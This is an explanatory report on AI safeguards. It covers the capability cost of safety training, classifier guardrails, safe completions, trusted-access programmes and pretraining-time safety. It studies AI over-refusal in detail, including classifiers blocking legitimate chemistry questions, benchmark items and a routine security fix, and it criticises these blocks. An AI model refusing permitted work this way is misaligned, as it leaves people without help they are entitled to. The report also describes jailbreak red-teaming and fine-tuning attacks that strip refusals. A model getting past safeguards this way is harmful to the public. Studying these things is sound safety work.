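So a developer needs to test safety again after every round of training, including rounds that have nothing to do with safety. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own work needs to do the same, though it may not realize that adapting the model can affect safety.

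### Do these results apply to the largest models?

Most of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Sun's 671-billion-weight model is much closer to a leading company's product. Its score on a knowledge test fell only slightly, which is encouraging, but that one test doesn't measure how well the model programs or works on a task for hours.

The training in the experiments is also cruder than a company's is likely to be. Huang's team added safety at the end, in a short round of training on safety data alone. DeepSeek's own account of R1 describes a final stage that aimed to make the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. A large developer also has the resources to notice a falling mathematics score and adjust the training. But it may train against far more kinds of misuse than a thousand examples cover, and outsiders can't tell how much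 this reduces the model's capability.

Safety training might reduce capability only slightly, whatever the model's size, if it mainly affects refusal. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, some evidence suggests that post-training changes a model's refusals more readily than its knowledge or reasoning. Researchers have found fairly localised parts of some models that are involved in refusal. But the survey notes that this evidence comes from selected models and doesn't show that reasoning is untouched. If refusal is this shallow, training could add it with little loss of capability, but it would also be easy to remove. Safety measures in pretraining might avoid that weakness, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that one such measure had only a marginal effect on general ability.

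There is little direct evidence about the leading models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform alike when no fallback occurs, but they share the same weights, so any capability lost to safety training would be missing from both. A better comparison would use the "helpful-only" version without safeguards that Anthropic describes in its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also lets some outside testers use versions with and without harmlessness training.

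Anthropic uses the helpful-only version mainly to find out what the model could do if misused, since the ordinary version's refusals would lower its scores on weapons-related tests. According to the system card, the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on dual-use or harmful biology tasks, and Anthropic thinks that some faults in its scientific judgement, such as overconfident plans, may be worse than in the ordinary version. So a model without safety training isn't necessarily more capable. But Anthropic mostly used an earlier snapshot for this work, and some of the difference may come from training that the snapshot had not yet received.

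Mythos 5.1 also set records on several outside benchmarks after completing its safety training, so any loss of capability from that training wasn't crippling. The training could still have lowered its scores by two or three points, which no one could detect from the finished model's scores alone.

### A comparison that would settle it

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) examines how much usefulness models lose to safety training in different languages. It compares a safety-trained model with a counterpart that had no safety training, because a model that answers badly in Swahili may have been bad at Swahili before the training. The paper counts any loss of usefulness on harmless requests, including needless refusals and vaguer answers as well as weaker reasoning.

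To test this on a leading model, the developer would put the same pretrained model through the full post-training recipe twice, once with the usual safety examples and once with ordinary training in their place, so that both versions get the same amount of training. The developer would repeat both runs a few times, since two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance.

Both versions would then do the same harmless tasks, with the same limit on how much text they could use for thinking. Xie's team allowed 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text, most of them a word or less) for thinking and answer together. Their reasoning model scored 28.7% on one broad knowledge test, while the ordinary model it came from scored 57.4%. Perhaps the reasoning model often reached the limit before it finished answering. Such a limit can make a model seem less capable when it only writes more.

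The developer should count refusals separately from wrong answers. Suppose that on 1,000 harmless questions, the version without safety training gets 800 right and 200 wrong, while the safety-trained version gets 770 right, gets 190 wrong and refuses 40. The safety-trained version scores 3 percentage points lower overall, but it got 80.2% of the questions it answered right. Unless it happened to refuse the hardest questions, its reasoning is probably intact, and the developer should work on the refusals.

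Detecting a small loss in capability requires a large test. If the versions with and without safety training both get about 90% of questions right, detecting a one-point difference with reasonable confidence takes roughly 7,000 questions, or fewer if the two versions tend to fail on the same ones. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, one lucky answer raises the score by more than 3 points. Developers should also publish the score for each test, because an average can hide a six-point loss in programming.

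Finally, evaluators should test both versions on the same harmful requests and jailbreaks. Otherwise a developer could report no loss of capability from safety training that didn't make the model any safer.

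## Can guardrails tell harmful requests from legitimate ones?

Careful training can protect a model's reasoning, but it doesn't help users when a guardrail blocks their harmless questions. Avoiding that depends on how well the guardrail separates harmful requests from legitimate ones. In the most capable hosted models, classifiers do much of this sorting.

### How a classifier guards a model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds such a system:

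1. **Rules.** Staff write the classifier's constitution as two lists in plain English. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes buying and purifying controlled chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry and the properties of household products.
2. **Examples.** A model without safety training writes requests and answers for the items on both lists. Other programs then translate, paraphrase or disguise them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier learns to look past the wording.
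3. **Training.** The developer trains the classifiers on these labelled examples, along with ordinary harmless conversations.
4. **Screening the request.** One classifier reads the request and scores how likely it is to be harmful.
5. **Screening the answer.** A second classifier scores the answer again after every token, so it can stop the model in the middle of a sentence.
6. **Threshold.** If either score is too high, the user gets a refusal or, in some products, an answer from a fallback model.

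Adding examples from the permitted list improved the classifiers' resistance to attack by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can have a stricter threshold without flagging it.

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. Under one limit, refusals could rise by at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful.

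### Why most blocked requests are harmless

When harmful requests are rare, even a classifier that seems very accurate can block mostly legitimate ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. It would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocked would be legitimate.

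In general, if b is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, then the harmful share of everything it blocks is

(c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b)).

Cutting f helps a lot:

| Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Harmful share of blocked requests |
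|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.05% | 99 | about 500 | 16.5% |

Even the better classifier is wrong about five out of every six requests it blocks, but that may still be acceptable. If answering a harmful request does 10,000 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, the cruder classifier prevents as much damage as 990,000 wrongful blocks would do, while wrongly blocking 9,999 requests. But if only one request in the million is harmful, it prevents on average as much damage as 9,900 wrongful blocks would do, while wrongly blocking about 10,000 requests, so it does slightly more harm than good. Judging a classifier therefore requires knowing how common misuse is as well as how accurate the classifier is.

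### What Anthropic measured

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype that put security well ahead of convenience. They invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it useless as a product.

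An improved version, whose rules covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. It blocked over 95% of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own training. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The prototype survived 3,000 hours of attack, but the figure of 0.38% extra refusals came from an improved version that had narrower rules and faced only automated tests. With rules about all the weapons the prototype covered, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 0.38% figure is also rather uncertain because it represents only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

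A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported on three successors. The first has one classifier read each answer together with the request, because an answer in coded language can look harmless alone. The second adds a classifier that uses little compute to check every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. In the third, the "production" system, a probe like the one used to protect Fable 5 does the first check with almost no extra compute. The probe can be oversensitive because a flag from it leads only to a closer look. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

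| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then expensive check | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production system adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run a model, compared with about 25% for the older pair in Sharma's test.

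The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with Sharma's 0.38%, but an older-style pair they measured themselves refused only 0.073% of requests. Compared with that pair, refusals fell by about a third. Some of the refused requests may also have been harmful, so 0.05% is not exactly a rate of wrong flags.

The security results are good, though too few attacks succeeded to rank the three newer systems confidently. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage system that preceded it, using automated tools and considerable effort. A jailbreak may also make the model less capable. When Cunningham's team applied two attacks to a set of graduate-level science questions, Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and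 49% with the other.

These low rates apply to narrow rules and average users. Sharma's chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the school and college chemistry questions in the MMLU test, but 26.05% of the much harder chemistry questions in GPQA. In ordinary conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% of requests on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of security, which suggests that small classifiers make some of them because they can't interpret advanced chemistry. The probe in the newer system, which takes little compute, has the same weakness and flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

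So a classifier can be precise about a narrow danger when most of its traffic is unrelated to the subject. A chemist could still get false alarms every day while the published average false-alarm rate stays below 0.1%.

### Judging the answer

OpenAI has tried to rely less on sorting harmful requests from legitimate ones. Its paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how the company's older model o3 handled two requests for the same information about setting off a firework charge electrically. o3 fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering problem but refused the one that began by asking how to light the charge from a distance. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge the intention behind a request, so its response depended on the wording.

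Their alternative, "safe completion", trains a model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a score for safety, s, and one for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

Suppose a full set of dangerous instructions gets h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous figures and tells the user where professionals find them might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours that answer. Under the new rules, the question is whether an answer would make harm materially easier. If the user says they want to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even harmless general information.

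Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and slightly more helpful on harmless ones. Human reviewers judged both versions' answers to 2,000 of the prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other answer more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties.

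The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, came on malicious prompts. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest mark, so any refusal with useful advice scores higher. The safe-completion version did slightly worse on safety when prompts openly sought help with crime, though its mistakes were generally milder.

GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, also did better than o3 on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Among the answers that broke the rules, 14.7% of GPT-5's had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to safe completions.

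The method works best when a general answer is enough. A student can learn how fireworks ignite, but a licensed technician who needs the exact current still has to look elsewhere. *ALTSTEER* (2026) more cautiously keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives, which makes refusals more useful but doesn't change who is refused.

### Both errors in use

Fable 5's classifiers in June 2026 covered far more than weapons, and independent testers soon found that they couldn't fully evaluate the model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives the share of test material that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus 4.8:

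| Test | Refused or passed on |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (ten tests of useful work) | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks for AI agents) | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18%, the second best of all models, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, but 55.56%, in 94th place, when refusals counted as failures. The classifiers must therefore have stopped more than a third of the questions. But the first score shows that Opus 4.8 could answer nearly all of those, so a user with this fallback switched on lost very little.

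Performance may drop more on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the classifiers brought in Opus 4.8. Part of the gap may be because the diverted tasks were harder. The switch could happen mid-task, and the programming tool recorded it in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they were grading. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to do its official evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the test's secret questions for 30 days.

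Exam questions aren't typical requests, and Anthropic has made its biology and cybersecurity classifiers much less sensitive since June. Still, these are among the few tests of over-blocking run by people outside the company.

Guardrails also let many harmful requests through. In a 2026 pilot of a counter-terrorism benchmark, almost a third of nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models gave meaningful help with terrorist activity. The testers asked each question once, with no jailbreaks or follow-up. The models refused outright 57% of the time, but in another 15% of cases they warned that the request was dangerous and answered anyway.

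Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, including two copies whose safety training someone had deliberately removed, so the result doesn't mean that a third of dangerous requests get past the best guardrails. Claude was among the safest. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about matters such as keeping an operation secret, which suggests that developers concentrated on the most obvious questions.

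### When the text isn't enough

In the same benchmark, the testers gave some requests an openly harmful purpose and others a research purpose, without changing the technical content. The models complied with 17% of the requests with a harmful purpose and 42% of those with a research purpose. Honest researchers deserve the extra help, but anyone can claim to be a researcher. Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers do this, making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

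Harmful and legitimate requests sometimes have identical text. Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same request for code to exploit a known software flaw, and 990 of them want to test their own systems while 10 plan an attack. A classifier that uses only the text has to allow all 1,000 requests or block them all, however well the developer trains it.

Now suppose the developer offers to verify users' identities. Of the 990 honest users, 900 pass the check, and so does one attacker with forged papers. Attackers make up about 0.1% of the verified group and 9% of the 99 people left over. If a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold for blocking is just under 1%. Attackers made up exactly 1% of the original group, so the developer would have blocked everyone. It can now answer the verified group and block the rest, which wrongly blocks 90 people instead of 990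 and stops nine of the ten attackers.

Users' behaviour can also be evidence of their intent. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company cut off several users without knowing whether they wanted to make a weapon. They had got around its geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work. Neither fact proves bad intent, but together they gave Anthropic more evidence than the biology questions alone could.

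### Trusted access in computer security

In OpenAI's example of how trusted access changes responses, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a working exploit for a published flaw in web software. The default version flags the chat or offers something defensive instead, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. It then invites people who do authorised security work to apply for verification.

Both companies now run tiered programmes of this kind. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's overview of its programme, Daybreak.

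| | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work, such as studying malware | Defense Access | Blue |
| Offensive work, such as authorised break-in tests | Red Team Access; Specialized Access for critical systems | Red |
| Open to individuals | Defense Access only | Blue only |
| What an individual has to provide | Government photo ID, perhaps a live selfie | Identity check and a physical security key |
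| Company's newest top models in the lowest tier | Looser guardrails on Mythos 5.2 | Standard guardrails on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Records of use | Anthropic keeps them, with some exemptions | Approval doesn't include an exemption |

The fifth row may matter most to a small defensive team. Anthropic's lowest tier gives the team the company's strongest model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's lowest tier reduces refusals only on certain older models, and the team must qualify for Red to get fewer refusals on the newest ones.

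Organisations have to prove much more for the offensive tiers. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised credentials needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic also requires background checks and limits the tier to 75 users per organisation. These conditions make sense because a criminal who takes over an approved account also gets its privileges.

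### Trusted access in the life sciences

The life-science programmes are narrower. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program loosens the biology guardrails for professional research and leaves the others in place. Anthropic enrolled the first participants around September 2026, in partnership with the US government, and at first only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Researchers can now apply for the biology capabilities of its successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

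OpenAI has separate models for this work, and its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. The Discovery tier provides an older model, with stricter monitoring, for everyday science such as reviewing papers and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. Companies apply under a business agreement, and laboratories at American universities have their own route. Vetted organisations can apply to use OpenAI's general models for biology through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

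An independent security researcher can therefore get some extra access from either company with a passport and a short wait, but a biologist seeking it from OpenAI needs an institutional affiliation. This difference is defensible because institutions have biosafety officers and locked laboratories. OpenAI considers such controls before admitting institutions to another of its programmes, which permits more detailed dual-use answers but still blocks help with weapons. The restriction to American universities is harder to justify on safety grounds, since a vaccine laboratory in Nairobi or Lyon may have equally good controls. OpenAI may have started with American institutions because they are easier for an American company to check.

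### Delay, data and exclusion

In November 2026, an engineer asked Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they were building. It found one that needed a one-line fix, but then the guardrails stopped the work. In a blog post, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer objects to waiting days for approval, giving up exemptions from data retention and handing over a passport, with no guarantee of acceptance. The engineer fixed the flaw with the open-weight model GLM 5.3 instead.

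Anthropic itself says that reviewing code and patching known problems are everyday tasks that need no verification. So this block was probably a false positive, and the remedy was a better classifier. Sending such users to a verification programme makes them do paperwork because of the developer's mistake.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. That is reasonable for planned work but far too slow for a team responding to a break-in, as Hugging Face's was in July. Red Team Access has a target of two weeks, and reviews are running late. Even after approval, users of either company's programme may run into blocks on permitted work.

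The complaint about data is only partly right. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work in the programme. For others, Anthropic is introducing a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud, where the customer's staff would normally do any human review. Until that system is widely available, a firm with confidential code may have to choose between keeping the code secret and getting access.

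Exclusion is the most lasting of the three problems. A freelance penetration tester can't apply for the offensive tier at either company, however good their reputation. A security firm can't automatically extend its access to its clients either. Anthropic requires separate approval for work on customers' systems, and OpenAI bars customer-facing use of Daybreak and directs firms to a partner programme. These rules keep unvetted people from getting access, but they favour large organisations with their own security staff.

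### The numbers developers should publish

Overall error rates can hide how often guardrails wrongly flag specialists' requests. Developers should therefore publish the rate of wrong flags separately for ordinary users, programmers, biology and chemistry students, and professionals in each restricted field. They should also publish the rate of missed harmful requests, both with and without jailbreaks.

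Wrong flags are fairly easy to measure. Reviewers can read a random sample of blocked requests and estimate how many were harmless. To measure a wrong-flag rate near 0.05% to within about a fifth of its value, a developer needs roughly 200,000 harmless requests, which should produce around 100 wrong flags. A large company handles that many requests very quickly.

Missed requests are much harder to count. In the earlier example, the classifier misses one harmful request and lets through about 990,000 harmless ones, so reviewers reading a random sample would almost certainly not see it. To estimate the miss rate, the developer has to plant harmful requests. If the classifier catches all of 300 planted requests, the true miss rate for requests of that kind is probably below 1%. Real attackers will try things the testers didn't think of, so the developer should also report how many hours skilled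 outsiders spent attacking the system and what they got it to produce.

The useful figures for a trusted access programme are the typical wait, the share of applicants rejected, how often approved users still get blocked, and how many approved accounts the developer later closes for misuse. A programme that rejects nearly everyone could have no recorded misuse and still do very little for defenders.

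The most useful measure would be how often classifiers wrongly flag professionals' requests over several versions. If that rate stays at 20% or 30% even as the classifiers get larger, the text of the remaining requests probably isn't enough to tell harmful ones from legitimate ones, and the developer will have to verify more people or accept more risk.

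## Does safety built in during pretraining hold up better?

Supporters of early measures expect them to survive attacks that get past classifiers and trained refusals. Several research teams have tested this by changing the pretraining text of language models and then attacking the models. Early measures are clearly better at keeping a model ignorant of a subject. Results are mixed when the aim is to change how a model behaves, and they depend largely on whether the developer still controls the model.

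### Six ways to change the text

Suppose the pretraining text includes a web page on the history of insecticides, and one paragraph explains how to make a related nerve agent. A developer can deal with it in six ways:

- Filtering documents: delete the whole page, including the harmless history.
- Filtering tokens: keep the page but stop the model from learning the dangerous words.
- Rewriting: have another model retell the page so that it keeps the history and explains the danger, without the recipe.
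- Adding refusals: turn the page into a conversation in which somebody asks for the recipe and the assistant declines and says why.
- Tagging: keep the text but scatter a special marker through it that means "potentially unsafe".
- Inserting reflections: add a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after every hundred words or so.

Filtering is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, while rewriting, refusals, tags and reflections let the model learn that the danger exists and are meant to shape how it responds. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from this difference in aims.

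### Keeping knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed pretraining documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Running an AI model over hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of computing, so they first searched for suspicious terms such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look, and a small classifier checked the rest. Both steps together used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. For their strictest filter, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the total.

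The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering. On a test of weapons-related biology in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall noticeably.

The team attacked the models by training them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. One of those later safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. It quickly stopped working even when the new training text was unrelated to biology, whereas such text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

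The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which a determined group could easily afford, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that it could run for longer. They expect attackers to find good training text harder to get than computing power. The fairly harmless research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. The models also had little dangerous knowledge to begin with. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the questions right on the standard biology test, where always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They removed the easily guessed questions before comparing models, but a leading model would have far more dangerous knowledge to remove.

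Deleting whole documents is also crude because it discards harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have truly dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. In one version, the medical words stayed in the model's input, but it wasn't trained to predict them. In a stricter version, a blank marker replaced them.

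To measure the effect, let C be the computing used to train the filtered model, and C′ the computing an unfiltered model would need to become equally good at predicting medical text. The slowdown is

C / C′.

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. If the filtered model took a week to train, an unfiltered model could become equally good at medicine on the same hardware in about a minute and a half if the filtering removed tokens, or in five to six hours if it removed whole documents. The slowdown grew steadily as models increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, which is the best evidence so far that filtering might work for frontier models.

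The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One model answered an open question by saying that bone cysts were a kind of bacteria. The models got slightly worse at biology, which is closely related to medicine, but not noticeably worse at other sciences or the humanities.

An attacker wouldn't face that 7,000-fold increase, however, because retraining a finished model takes much less compute than training a new one. Rathi and Radford also measured retraining, comparing their filtered models with one that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning. The model trained with medical tokens removed needed about 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned model to catch up with an unfiltered one. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. That is a much weaker result for document filtering than O'Brien's, though the two studies covered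 different subjects and compared filtering with different safeguards.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add active suppression to filtering. Let L(w) be the model's error on some text with weights w, and η a small step size. Ordinary training replaces w with w − η∇L(w), which reduces the error. Every so often, the researchers take a step the other way on medical text, to

w + η∇L(w),

which makes the model worse at it. At one billion weights, their model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a merely filtered one to reach the unfiltered model's level. Stronger suppression also costs some skill at predicting the text the developer wanted to keep, but this trade-off improved as the models got larger.

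### Changing how the model behaves

Maini and colleagues scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They had a model rewrite the moderately harmful text in a dozen styles, from podcasts to classroom lectures. A page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the most harmful text into refusals, then turned those refusals into "moral education" articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

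They tested the approach on models with 1.7 billion weights. After the same post-training, which included safety examples, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, so the pretraining seemed to make no difference. The team then trained them briefly on school mathematics, as a customer might, and much of the standard model's caution disappeared. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards, with each row from the third onwards adding to the one before:

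| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Tags added, and used to steer the answers | 8.4% |

The last step relies on SafeBeam, a procedure that runs while the model is answering. It develops several possible continuations at once and repeatedly drops the half that the model rates most likely to lead to the "potentially unsafe" marker. This is partly a guardrail around the model, and whoever runs an open-weight copy can leave it out. But the early training also mattered. When the team introduced the tags only in post-training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

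The evidence on over-blocking is mixed. The researchers acknowledge a modest loss of helpfulness from needless refusals, but they found no such loss in a test with 300 harmless prompts on sensitive topics.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used reflections to make a model check its own text as it writes. A small safety classifier judged each passage of pretraining text, and the model learned to write these verdicts along with the text. The training text ended after an unsafe verdict, which taught the model to stop there. Their main model had 1.7 billion weights, and the benefits persisted in versions from 135 million to 4 billion.

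When the team deliberately trained this model on harmful examples, it complied with 7% of harmful requests. A standard model and Maini's safety-pretrained model both complied with more than 75%. With SafeBeam, Maini's model still complied with more than 60%.

However, the 7% figure depends on the developer's help. The team mixed 30 of its own safety examples into the attacker's training data and prompted the model to start each answer with a reflection. Without these measures, compliance rose to 79.5%. Even after harmless training, compliance rose from zero to about 21%. Reflections could therefore help a company that lets customers adapt a model on the company's own servers, but they offer little protection once an attacker has the weights.

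### When to begin

Maini's team changed the training text from the first token. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* examines whether waiting would be better. The researchers, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout. They tested each setup with and without tags.

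Starting immediately cost no measurable ability. These are the scores in per cent, including two of the seven tests separately:

| Measures begin after | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of tokens | 37.2 | 12.7 | 7.4 |
| 20% | 36.7 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| 60% | 35.6 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1 | 6.0 | 4.9 |

The earliest start did best on average, perhaps because the rewritten text was high quality. But we can't learn much about whether such measures would damage advanced reasoning from a model that solves only 7% of school mathematics problems.

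The safest starting point varied with the test and with how the model generated its answers:

| Test | Ordinary generation | With SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Against computer-optimised jailbreaks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary generation, the model that had read only safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining. Starting safety measures earlier led to slightly fewer needless refusals with ordinary generation and slightly more with SafeBeam. With SafeBeam, though, the answers the model did give were more often helpful when the measures started earlier.

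The researchers suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has learned language and facts well. SafeBeam relies on the link between the tag and harmful text, so more training with tags should help it. They also found that harmful and harmless text were easier to tell apart in a model's internal activity when the safety measures began early, especially with tags.

Models that started on safety material earlier also trained on more of it, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of timing. Quantity alone can't explain the results, though, because the models that trained on the most safety material weren't consistently the safest. The study supports teaching a model about harm after it has learned the basics. It doesn't support leaving safety until the end, because the delayed models trained on safe text for the first part of pretraining, and even the last to start on safety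 material did so with 40% of pretraining left.

### Does a model need to know about harm to refuse it?

Safe-only text did badly in both of these studies. Maini's team thinks a model that has never seen harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on toxic language. They pretrained models with a billion weights on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text the same, so any harm couldn't come from having less of it.

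They then tried to make the models less toxic. The most effective method was steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way. These are the toxicity scores on one test, from 0 to 100:

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
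| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic at first but much easier to correct. The researchers suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing it disturbs those ideas too. With more examples, the model represents toxicity along a more distinct direction. The benefit peaked at 10% 4chan data and then shrank. Strong steering harmed the 4chan model's general text prediction more than the clean model's, but weak steering did almost no harm to either.

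These results seem to contradict the success of filtering in biology and medicine. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of study differ because one concerns behaviour and the other concerns exact knowledge. A model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with a crime, from almost any text about people, and needs no precise facts to act on it. Making a virus more infectious takes exact knowledge found in relatively few documents, and a model that was never trained on them doesn't have that knowledge to reveal. This fits the observation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering works better on broad fields than on narrow behaviours.

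Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. They trained their models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and refused other questions no more than before. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, which would be severe over-blocking.

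The researchers think the token-filtered model only has to recognise unfamiliar words, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are toxic. But the filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. A developer could teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to refuse questions about infectious disease while answering ones about neurology.

O'Brien's explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly, which would require removing knowledge and changing behaviour in the same model under the same attacks. In the meantime, a developer can do both by removing detailed laboratory methods for making viruses more dangerous and keeping rewritten text that explains what biological weapons are and why people shouldn't make them.

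### Working out what the filter removed

A model may also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. To study this, Li, Tang and colleagues built a small artificial world of drugs and their effects. They kept sentences such as "drug B can cause heart failure", because patients need to know about side effects, but removed all instructions for causing harm, such as telling somebody who wants to cause heart failure to use drug B. They then pretrained a model with 135 million weights on the remaining text and taught it to refuse harmful requests.

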